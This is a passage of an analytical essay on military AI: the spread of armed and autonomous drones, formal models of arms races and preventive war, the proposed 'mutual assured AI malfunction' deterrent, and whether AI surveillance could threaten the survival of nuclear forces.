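This leaves few choke points, the stages of production at which outsiders can block a newcomer. Autonomous weapons require nothing as rare, or as easy for governments to control, as the ore, centrifuges and high-speed fuses needed for a nuclear weapon. Few states could build an autonomous weapon that met a professional army's demands, which would include being reliable, lawful and able to face an equal opponent. But a less scrupulous government or an armed group could make do with a crude version. Altmann and Sauer concluded that if one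 leading state deployed autonomous weapons, others would very likely follow, and that an arms race could result.

Horowitz was less sure that military AI would spread so freely. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) points out that training an advanced algorithm can take a great deal of computing hardware, although running it takes much less. Military software also needs protection against jamming, hacking and false signals. Some of it, such as a program that coordinates a whole battle, may have no civilian counterpart to copy. US restrictions since 2022 on exporting advanced AI chips to China show that choke points can exist, though they matter more for training large models than for the small image-recognition programs that steer a drone.

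### How far it had spread by 2026

Altmann and Sauer put the number of countries developing armed drones at two in 2001 and ten in 2016, and thought any of them could obtain autonomous weapons of some military value. The closest recent figures come from the campaign group Drone Wars UK, which counts states that operate large, reusable armed drones such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. Its *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) found 26 such states, and its *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) found 48. Its latest list, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), has 54 entries.

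These figures count operators, whereas Altmann and Sauer counted developers, so the two are not directly comparable. A few entries are also doubtful. Jordan has reportedly withdrawn its Chinese drones from service, and Turkish forces may be operating the drones in Somalia. Smaller drones are even harder to track. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems* estimates that more than 100 countries have military drones of some kind, but says it is almost impossible to tell from public sources which ones.

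Even allowing for these problems, armed drones have spread quickly, mainly because Turkey and China sold them. Drone Wars UK reports that 24 countries have obtained their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. Africa received about two military drone transfers a year from 1995 to 2019 and nearly 13 a year from 2020 to September 2023, according to data from CNAS (2024), an American research institute. The United States rarely exported armed drones, even after it relaxed its reading of an international export-control arrangement in 2020. Its restraint did not stop other suppliers, which supports Altmann and Sauer's claim about choke points. But the buyers acquired finished, remotely controlled aircraft, often with training from the manufacturer, so these sales are not evidence that states are copying or stealing autonomous software.

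The best evidence about autonomy comes from Ukraine, where the software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight has become a cheap accessory. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes a mass-produced module that costs $50 to $100. It also cites research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington institute, in which such guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million small piloted ones in 2025, so even a modest share fitted with such a module would be a very large number.

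Opinions on the importance of this technology have shifted during the war. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) thought the battlefield AI revolution had not yet arrived, although Russia and Ukraine had both been working on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found real progress in partial autonomy but called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. By 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art, AI guidance had moved from short-range drones to ones that strike well behind the front. A defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military intelligence, that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions at targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Janes says the Hornet's optical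 system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. The source did not say how often a person chose the target first.

In August 2026, Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed an unconfirmed report that fully autonomous drones had killed people in a test in Ukraine. The journal argued that other states might start adapting to such weapons without waiting for proof. If so, a rumour of deployment could have some of the same effects as actual deployment.

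There is less evidence that armed groups are acquiring autonomy. Hamas, Hizbullah and Islamic State had all used armed drones by 2017. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and to 260 in the first half of 2023. However, they conclude that human skills, such as flying drones and evading countermeasures, have so far spread from conflict zones, but knowledge of AI has not.

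Altmann and Sauer were therefore right about how fast armed drones would spread and about the weakness of controls. It is still largely unclear whether their forecast about autonomous weapons will prove right. Guidance software has become cheap in one war, but there is little public evidence yet that many states are taking the next step and copying a leader's autonomous weapons.

### Richardson's model of an arms race

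Even if many states acquire such weapons, they may stop at a level that satisfies them. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, who studied the causes of war between the 1910s and his death in 1953, devised a simple model of when two rivals will stop. Let x and y be the two states' levels of armament. Each level changes over time according to

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The first term represents fear, which makes a state arm faster the more weapons its rival has. The coefficient k sets the strength of this effect for the first state, and l for the second. The second term represents the burden of the state's own weapons, which slows its arming, with a or b setting the strength. The last term, g or h, represents grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

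The two states' armaments reach a stable level if ab is greater than kl, that is, if the burden of arms outweighs the reaction to the rival. If kl is greater than ab and both states have grievances, their armaments grow without limit. If the states are identical, with a = b = 0.8 and g = h = 10, each state's armaments settle at 10/(0.8 − k), provided k is below 0.8.

| Reaction rate (k = l) | Level of arms on each side |
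|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at about 33 |
| 0.7 | Settles at 100 |
| 0.9 | Never settles: starting from zero, about 172 after 10 years and 639 after 20 |

When a race is close to the limit, a small rise in the reaction rate or a small fall in the burden can thus have a large effect. At a reaction rate of 0.7, cutting a and b from 0.8 to 0.75 doubles the final level from 100 to 200. Cheap drones might reduce the burden, because a government can add thousands of them without giving up much else. Secrecy about software might raise the reaction rate. Horowitz expects governments to assume the worst about a rival's progress in AI because they cannot watch it as they would watch an aircraft carrier being built.

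In the model, restraint by one side can be enough to stop the race. If one state reacts at 0.9 but the other at only 0.6, kl is 0.54, below the 0.64 of ab, so the race stops at 170 for the more fearful state and 140 for the calmer one.

Richardson fitted his equations to the military budgets of Europe's two alliances in the years before the First World War, but a handful of annual figures is too few to test them rigorously. He thought the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations leave out bargaining, deception and changes of government, and they assume that each side can see how well armed the other is. That assumption is often false for military AI, so a state may react to an estimate that its own analysts have inflated.

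### Whether arms races lead to war

Richardson's equations describe arsenals, which can grow for decades without a war, as the American and Soviet ones did. Political scientists have studied how often arms races end in war. In the best-known early study, from 1979, Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that took place during an arms race, but in only 3 of the other 71.

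Critics objected that Wallace had counted each pair of opposing countries in the two world wars separately, which multiplied the cases in which an arms race preceded a war. In 1983 Paul Diehl counted the wars differently and used another measure of military build-up. He found that only a quarter of the disputes with a mutual build-up led to war, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his data had no such build-up before them. Later research by Susan Sample found a link between build-ups and escalation mainly before 1945. Nuclear weapons are one plausible reason for the change, since they make escalation much more dangerous.

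All of these studies have trouble separating cause from symptom. Two countries that expect to fight over a province will both buy weapons, and may then go to war whether or not the weapons made things worse. The evidence, none of which involves AI, is good enough to treat an arms race as a warning sign, particularly between states without nuclear weapons, but not to estimate how much risk the race itself adds.

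### The case that military AI is not an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre denies that an AI arms race is under way. He first observes that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. He then applies Wallace's definition, under which an arms race occurs when two or more comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because they are competing with each other. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation normal. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25.

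Military AI fell far short of this. Scharre cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon devoted $5 billion to AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. He admits that such estimates are crude, because AI is part of many other programmes. Private companies invested far more, but mostly in products that are not weapons.

Scharre's conclusion was sound for 2021, but military spending has since grown. The proposed American military budget of $1.5 trillion is about twice the 2020 budget, before adjusting for inflation. It includes $54 billion to $74 billion for drones and drone defences, which would be 4 or 5 per cent of the total. Drones and drone defences are a different category from AI research, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. American spending may now be approaching Wallace's threshold, but an arms race by this definition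 needs at least two participants, and China's official military budget grew by about 7 per cent a year in the first half of the 2020s, which is fast but below the threshold.

Scharre is worried about the competition even though it is not an arms race. He thinks it is better described as a security dilemma, which can leave both sides worse off even if neither spends much. During the First World War, Germany developed and used poison gas partly because it feared French work on the same weapon. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither army gained a significant advantage. He fears a similar outcome if rivals automate their forces to keep up with each other's speed.

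He is also concerned that armed forces in a hurry will skip tests. During the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The pressure came from a funding deadline, so the case shows that haste is dangerous but not that competition between states causes it. Still, believing they are in a race could rush armed forces in the same way. Lawfare quotes Hegseth predicting that military AI "is going to be a race" and saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning a mismatch between what an AI system does and what people intend.

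### Why a declining state might attack

An arms race that one side is winning creates a different danger, because the losing side may decide to fight before the gap widens. War destroys things that both sides value, so they should prefer a bargain that gives each what it could expect from fighting. They may fail to reach one because the rising state cannot credibly promise to remain generous once it is strong, when nothing will force it to keep its word. Scholars call this a commitment problem. The political scientist James Fearon proposed this explanation in 1995, and Robert Powell later developed it.

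A simple model shows how large the shift in power must be. Two states divide something worth 1 in every year. The declining state values next year's benefits at a fraction d of this year's. If it fights now, it pays a cost c once and can expect a share p1 of the disputed good for ever after, which is worth

p1/(1 − d) − c.

If it waits, the most that its rival can offer this year is everything, worth 1. Next year the declining state can demand only what it could get by fighting then, when its share would be p2. It therefore fights now if

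p1/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d(p2/(1 − d) − c).

If d = 0.9, p1 = 0.6 and c = 1, fighting now is worth 6 − 1 = 5. If the state's share will drop to 0.3, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.8, so it fights. If its share will drop only to 0.55, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (5.5 − 1) = 5.05, so it prefers peace. With these numbers, the state fights if its future share will be below about 0.54.

The pace of decline matters as much as its size. Suppose the share still falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but by 0.03 a year over ten years. After the first year it is 0.57, and waiting is worth 5.23, compared with 5 for war. Waiting is also worth more than war in every later year. The declining state ends up just as weak, but it never loses enough in a single year to make an immediate war worthwhile.

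Peace is also more likely when war would be more destructive. If c rises to 5, half the total value the states are dividing, fighting now is worth only 1. The state can get that much by accepting this year's offer, even if it gets nothing afterwards, so no future decline would lead it to fight. A nuclear war would do far more damage than this. Under this model, a deliberate preventive war against a nuclear power therefore looks unlikely, unless leaders believe they can keep it limited or expect that giving way peacefully would lose them more than the disputed good.

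Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might create such an expectation. If governments believe that artificial general intelligence would give its owner enough power to dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to go to war to stop a rival from getting it. The incentive is strongest when the rival can't credibly promise not to use that power. In the model, giving up everything would then be worth less than nothing, and even a very damaging war might seem preferable. The argument depends on governments believing that AI will confer such power, though both authors doubt that it will.

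### Who gains from military AI, and how fast

Horowitz's 2018 article is a good guide to the size and pace of the shift, though it covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. He bases his forecast on a theory of how military innovations spread, which holds that an innovation's effect on the balance of power depends on how much money and organisational change it requires.

If armed forces can adapt civilian AI, it will spread quickly and many countries will benefit. Horowitz mentions Singapore, South Korea and Israel, as well as rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, that struggle to recruit soldiers. An early lead would be brief, and the gap between the United States, China and everyone else might narrow. But if the most valuable applications are purely military, they will spread slowly. The states that already have the strongest forces would gain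 most, and small differences between them could matter a lot.

In both cases armed forces have to reorganise before they benefit, which usually takes years. By the middle of the nineteenth century every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its forces rapidly. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first used its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, with less invested in battleships, turned carriers into floating airfields. Horowitz suggests the United States could repeat Britain's mistake, since leading armed forces often fail to see why they should change. He cites the US Navy's decision to buy a refuelling drone instead of a stealthy armed one based on its experimental X-47B.

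This history suggests that military AI will usually shift power gradually, by amounts too small in any one year to justify a preventive war. Software might shift power faster, since a new program could reach thousands of existing drones in a single update, whereas a new class of ship takes a decade to build. AI that speeds up research in general might also shorten the other delays. Horowitz left artificial general intelligence outside his analysis, but doubted that one country could gain a large enough lead to secure its position before others caught up.

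Specialists still disagree on that question. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, considers whether such an AI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. The second outcome would spread power instead of concentrating it, and would give a declining state little reason to attack one particular rival. Nobody has yet observed AI shift military power on the scale the model requires.

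### Shifts that rivals cannot see

The model assumes that both states know how far power will shift. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dropped this assumption in a 2014 theory. They treat a shift in power as the result of a state's decision to invest in new weapons. If a rival can see the investment and would respond with a successful attack, the state has no reason to begin. The threat of preventive war should therefore make large, visible shifts rare. The danger comes from large shifts that a state might achieve in secret. A government may gamble on not being caught, and its rival may attack on a mistaken suspicion. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that Iraq had already abandoned.

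With the earlier numbers, a declining state might go to war even if it thinks its rival probably has no secret AI project. If the rival has one, the declining state's share will fall to 0.3 and waiting is worth 2.8. If not, its share will stay at 0.6 and waiting is worth 5.5. War is worth 5 either way, so the state will fight if it puts the probability of a project above about 19 per cent. This threshold assumes that war does little damage and that the shift in power is very large. It would be higher if war were more destructive or the shift were smaller.

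States can easily suspect that a rival is making progress in AI, but that progress is hard to measure. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), notes that analysts could compare deployed systems, research spending, manufacturing or business adoption, and disagree about which of these matter for strategic advantage. They can therefore support almost any account of who is ahead by choosing the right statistics. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, this uncertainty is dangerous only if the hidden shift in power could also be large. A secret project that leaders expected to overturn the nuclear balance might justify a war, while an undisclosed improvement in drone guidance hardly would.

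### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Sabotage is a possible alternative to preventive war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued that states would sabotage any rival making an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They called the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

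Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang started from the fear behind preventive war. They argued that no major power could safely let a rival gain sole control of a superintelligent AI, one that far surpassed human experts, or lose control of one. A threatened state would therefore try to stop its rival's project. It might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the AI's training, then attack the computers or their power supply more openly, and finally bomb the data centres. They thought such attacks would be feasible because data centres are large and fragile. Since each state would know this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They wanted governments to make the stand-off more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and keeping data centres away from cities.

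Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is comparable to nuclear deterrence. A state that has suffered a nuclear attack knows it, and its threat to retaliate is plausible. Under MAIM, a state must act before it is harmed, based on an estimate that a rival is getting too close to dominance. No agreed line separates ordinary AI development from a bid for dominance, and a state that waits for clear evidence may act too late. Better algorithms could also let a project reach its goal without visibly expanding its data centres.

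The sabotage might not work, either. A state could spread its computing over many sites, bury some of them or keep copies of its models elsewhere. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Repeated sabotage might delay an AI project long enough to matter, but a government that expected only a short delay would have more reason to escalate to bombing.

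The threat could also provoke what it is meant to prevent. A state that expects attacks on its data centres has reason to hide them, work faster and prepare to retaliate. Hiding them makes its progress harder to judge, which in Debs and Monteiro's theory is the condition for a mistaken war. An air raid on a nuclear power's most valuable industry is also an act of war, even if the attacker describes it as something less.

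Supporters can reply that sufficiently frightened states will consider sabotage anyway, and that it is better to agree on limits in advance. This is a reasonable case for talks about limits, but it doesn't establish that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, and no state has publicly tested that threat by attacking a rival's AI project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only that carefully designed deterrence may "perhaps" be an alternative to racing, and they put more weight on cooperation.

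## AI surveillance and the survival of nuclear forces

A state that falls behind in conventional weapons can still deter an attack if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive one. Most of these weapons rely on either hardening or concealment. Hardened missiles sit in underground concrete silos, which only a very close explosion can destroy. Satellites mapped the silos long ago, so a silo's safety depends on how accurate the attacker's missiles are. Concealed missiles travel on trucks or submarines, which are much more fragile than silos and are safe only if an attacker can't locate them in time. Bombers can scatter to other airfields in a crisis, but until then they stand at known bases, where even small drones may reach them.

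In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that technology was weakening both kinds of protection, with leaps in accuracy undercutting hardening and a revolution in remote sensing undercutting concealment. They estimated that an American land-based missile had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and more than 74 per cent by 2017. For a submarine-launched missile, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent. A review published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, says that modern sensors, unlike those of the Cold War, observe persistently and transmit their data in real time. AI adds to the danger because it can search that data for a few mobile missile launchers.

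Some countries' nuclear forces are more exposed to AI surveillance than others'. Russia and China have silos, mobile launchers and submarines. Britain relies entirely on four submarines and usually has one on patrol. North Korea relies mostly on mobile launchers, in a country about half the size of the United Kingdom.

### Tracking a mobile launcher

The Soviet Union brought its first road-mobile intercontinental missile into service in 1976, according to the Russian International Affairs Council. In a crisis the launchers would scatter over a wide area, often under forest, so an attacker would need far more warheads to be sure of destroying them. To overcome this, the attacker must collect images or signals, combine them, recognise the launcher, follow it continuously, pass its position to a weapon, and strike before it has moved too far.

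Satellites with ordinary cameras are now cheap and take sharp images, but they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold over land about 30 per cent of the time on average. Using hourly weather records for 2021, they found that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases would all have been visible at once for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

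Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. One radar mode produces images, and another detects moving objects from a slight change in the frequency of their echoes, so it loses track of a launcher that parks. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, but Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the satellites in the 2007 study. The hundred needed to match one of those satellites would cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion, compared with about $1 billion for an additional satellite of the 2007 design. Small satellites therefore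 allow more frequent passes. So far they have not made radar coverage much cheaper per square kilometre, though mass production might.

Drones can get closer than satellites, but they would have to enter the rival's airspace, which is an act of aggression in peacetime and dangerous in war. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that covering the areas where launchers might be would take dozens of drones, because each sees only what is in its line of sight. Satellites can also locate a radio transmitter by comparing its signal at several points in orbit. A launcher crew can defeat this by keeping silent, transmitting in short bursts or using land lines.

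AI helps an attacker most in combining this data and searching it for launchers. *AI and ISR* describes software that searches radar images, acoustic signatures and radio emissions simultaneously and compares anomalies across them, a task that used to take weeks. Combining sensors can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose 100 launchers share a country's roads with 500,000 lorries, and software correctly flags 99 per cent of the launchers but also 1 per cent of the lorries. It will flag 99 launchers and 5,000 lorries, so about one alert in 50 is real. If a second sensor with the same error rates checks every alert, about 98 launchers and 50 lorries remain. This works only if the two sensors' errors are unrelated, and a lorry disguised to fool both would still be flagged.

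Recognition software can also fail without anyone noticing. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program trained to find a single missile viewed at an oblique angle. When tested on several missiles viewed from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. The test was made public in 2021, and image recognition has improved since. But an attacker still has few pictures of how a rival's launchers would look in wartime, because the rival may never practise its full set of disguises where satellites can see them.

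A single sighting of a mobile launcher soon goes out of date. A launcher moving at 60 km/h can travel 30 km in 30 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres (π × 30²), an area larger than Luxembourg. The area grows with the square of the time, so after ten minutes it is only about 314 square kilometres. Pimpale puts the usual gap between passes by radar satellites at about 30 minutes. MacDonald (2021) simulated satellite constellations and attacks on launchers in *Hide and Seek*, and found that reliable tracking would take at least 50 radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

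AI cannot shorten a missile's flight. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and cruise missiles would take hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. An attacker could in theory send a missile new coordinates in flight, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, for fear that an enemy could interfere. Ballistic missile warheads also separate about ten minutes after launch and cannot change course afterwards.

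The attacker's remaining option is to barrage the whole area the launcher could have reached. If one warhead can destroy a launcher anywhere within 5 km, it covers about 79 square kilometres. Covering 2,800 square kilometres then takes at least 36 warheads, and attacking 100 launchers this way would take 3,600, roughly twice as many as the United States deploys. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that an attacker would need several to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can use many roads or leave them.

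An attacker could reduce these numbers by firing from nearby. A submarine close to the coast could fire a missile on a low, fast path that covers 2,000 km in about ten minutes. The launcher could by then be anywhere in a circle of 314 square kilometres, which four or five warheads might cover. But the submarine would have to get into position unnoticed, and many Russian and Chinese launchers could move further inland.

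In peacetime an attacker may not need to track launchers. Pimpale notes that Russia and China generally keep theirs in known garrisons and send them out in a crisis. This makes surveillance most dangerous at the start of a crisis. A rival that sees crews preparing to leave may conclude that it has a few hours to destroy the whole force. Under the strike threshold, its expected loss from striking first would be lower during those hours than afterwards, so it has a reason to strike quickly even if it can't track any launchers after they disperse.

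### Disguise and decoys

A state can disguise its missile launchers as ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked just like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran think that even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of such lorries on Soviet roads. They also expect that a state could use generative AI to produce false radio transmissions and could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

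Decoys work by forcing the attacker to spread its weapons across real and false targets. If each of 100 launchers has nine decoys that look and behave like it, the attacker faces 1,000 targets. If it has enough weapons to destroy 500, it will on average destroy 50 real launchers and leave 50 intact, however accurate its weapons are. Better recognition software helps the attacker only if the decoys differ from the launchers in a way that a sensor can detect.

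AI recognition can also be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a program misclassifies them. The same altered image often fools programs that different teams trained, so a state might be able to design camouflage against software it has never seen. Researchers have broken many proposed defences, but they have not found an attack that works against every program. Most of this research used digital images, and hiding a missile launcher from several kinds of sensor at once is harder.

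Edward Geist argued in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI may help deception at least as much as detection. The side hiding its launchers knows which ones are real and only has to create doubt, while the attacker has to resolve that doubt for every target, usually without being able to check its conclusions before striking. Geist's argument is theoretical, but it gives a reason to doubt the common assumption that more sensors must make the battlefield more transparent.

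Hiding also takes resources and limits how launchers can be used. Convincing decoys need vehicles, crews and routines, and a launcher that never leaves a tunnel loses much of the benefit of being mobile. In one possible contest described by Pimpale, the defender covers remote roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar, and then with cloth, which blocks cameras. The attacker responds with satellite lasers that detect exhaust gases escaping through the mesh, and the defender has to seal the tunnels or power its launchers electrically. This may keep the missiles safe, but it leaves the defender with an expensive network of fixed shelters like those the United States considered and abandoned for its MX missile in the 1980s. No country has yet put satellites in orbit that can pick out one lorry by its exhaust, but Pimpale thinks a defender could set up mesh tunnels, jammers and decoys within a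 few months.

### Tracking submarines

Sound is the main way to detect submarines, because radio waves and light fade quickly in seawater. At a certain depth, differences in temperature and pressure trap sound in a channel where it can travel for hundreds of miles. In the Cold War the United States laid lines of underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The microphones gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft or attack submarines then searched the area. Longer-range missiles later let Soviet submarines stay in defended waters near home, but the US Navy often followed them there. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, quoted by Pimpale, said his staff could "do a body count and know exactly where they were".

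Long before modern AI, the US Navy could track many Soviet missile submarines because they were noisy. Today's submarines are much quieter, and the sea's background noise hides weak sounds. Machine learning can extract fainter signals from that noise. If sound spreads equally in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so software that detects a signal ten times weaker extends the range by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and the searchable area by a factor of ten. A submarine that is ten times quieter cancels that gain. Even Pimpale, who thinks AI could make a disarming strike possible, does not expect better listening alone to take away the submarine's advantage.

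A ship can also send out a pulse of sound and listen for the echo, which reveals even a silent submarine. The range is about 50 to 100 km. Even at 100 km, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take more than 300 ships. Each pulse also reveals the ship's own position.

Other sensors have shorter ranges or depend on favourable conditions. Chinese researchers have reported a magnetic detector that works at 6 km, but a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the range takes an eightfold gain in sensitivity. Satellite lasers might reach about 200 metres down, but not through clouds or ice.

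The evidence on radar is more disputed. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale cites research showing that radar satellites can detect a moving submarine's wake in certain conditions. Fetter and Sankaran agree that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 cm, but think a satellite could detect them only if its operators already knew where to look, because radar loses resolution when it scans a wide area. A submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves. Missile submarines on patrol can usually stay deep and move slowly, so wake detection is a greater danger to submarines in shallow coastal waters.

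Underwater drones could follow a submarine once something else has found it, and AI could help them navigate without a pilot. But they would still need power and a way to report. Batteries run down, diesel engines are noisy, and small vehicles carry less sensitive sensors. A drone can send a message by sound, which is slow and may reveal its position, or come up to use radio and risk losing its target. For these reasons, Horowitz doubts that drones and sensors will make the oceans transparent. He adds that even monitoring the known chokepoints that British and Chinese submarines have to pass through would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

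The success of a strike on a submarine can depend on how quickly its position is reported. A submarine at 5 knots covers about 9 km in an hour. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a submarine within 3.6 km, an area of about 41 km². If the weapon arrives half an hour after the sighting, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of 67 km², and two or three charges might be enough. If it takes six hours, the area grows to 9,700 km² and the attacker needs more than 230. Once found, a submarine is easier to track than a lorry, but finding it is much harder.

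Experts disagree about whether nuclear forces will become easier or harder to find in the longer term. Lieber and Press expected advances in sensors and data analysis to favour the searching side. In a 2025 study, Tom Stefanick concluded that the hiding side stood to gain more over the next 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right, but argues that a country with much better AI could still gain a temporary lead, because software improves in months while a new class of submarine takes at least five years. Such a lead is possible, but it would also depend on satellites and underwater drones that the attacker would have to build in large numbers.

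### How many weapons would survive

Even a very good tracking system may leave an attacker exposed to retaliation. Suppose it lets the attacker find and destroy each of 100 launchers with probability q, independently of the others. On average, 100(1 − q) launchers survive, and the probability that none survives is q¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher (q) | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
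|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher has almost no chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99% chance for each, it is more likely than not to suffer retaliation, and a single missile could destroy a city.

A high q is difficult to achieve because all six steps of the tracking chain must work. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, the chain works about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶), and about 26 launchers survive. If AI made data fusion and recognition perfect but left the other four steps unchanged, the chain would work 81 per cent of the time, and about 19 launchers would survive. For q to reach 0.99, every step would have to work about 99.8 per cent of the time.

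In reality, whether one launcher survives would be linked to whether the others do, because all the launchers might use the same camouflage and all the satellites might depend on the same recognition software or data link. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the attacker's system works as designed, with q at 0.99, and a 20 per cent chance that an unforeseen disguise defeats much of it, in which case q falls to 0.54 and 46 launchers survive on average. Across both cases, q still averages 0.9 and an average of ten launchers still survive, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.003 per cent to about 29 per cent.

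The assumption of independence can therefore mislead in both directions, because one breakthrough, such as breaking the code in which launchers report their positions, could expose the whole force, and one mistake could spare half of it. An attacker couldn't know in advance which would happen, since it can't rehearse against the real target.

A first strike may not need to destroy every enemy missile if missile defences can stop the survivors. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. If ten enemy missiles with one warhead each survive, and the defence fires four interceptors at each, every warhead has about a 4 per cent chance (0.45⁴) of getting through, and the chance that at least one does is about a third. This again assumes that interceptors fail independently and that the enemy uses no decoys,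 which favours the defence. If 26 missiles survived, the defence would have fewer than two interceptors for each.

### The case that a large AI lead could disarm a rival

Pimpale has made one of the most detailed public arguments that AI could end assured retaliation. In Pimpale's scenario, set in the mid-2030s, one superpower has a large lead in AI and uses it to make military engineering much cheaper. It could then afford systems that were previously too expensive: radar and laser satellites that monitor the whole world, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived its first strike. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI simply finding every launcher. Pimpale estimates that a disarming capability would take two to five years to build once the lead was large enough.

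The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, a Cold War planning term for the price of a weapon relative to the price of neutralising it. In Pimpale's example, an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the retaliator can add missiles more cheaply than the attacker can add defences against them. If AI reduces the interceptor's price to $100,000, the attacker can outbuild its rival. That is a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut military hardware costs by an order of magnitude, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

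It is hard to justify even a tenfold reduction from the accounts of the two space companies that Pimpale uses as evidence. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales about a fifth. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent pays for producing and launching their rockets and other products. If AI made everything else free, total costs would fall by half to two-thirds. A tenfold cut would also require AI to eliminate most of the production costs. Pimpale answers that these costs include engineering labour as well, and that bought-in parts are expensive mainly because of their development and testing. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. This argument is reasonable for some parts, but nobody has shown that it holds for whole constellations.

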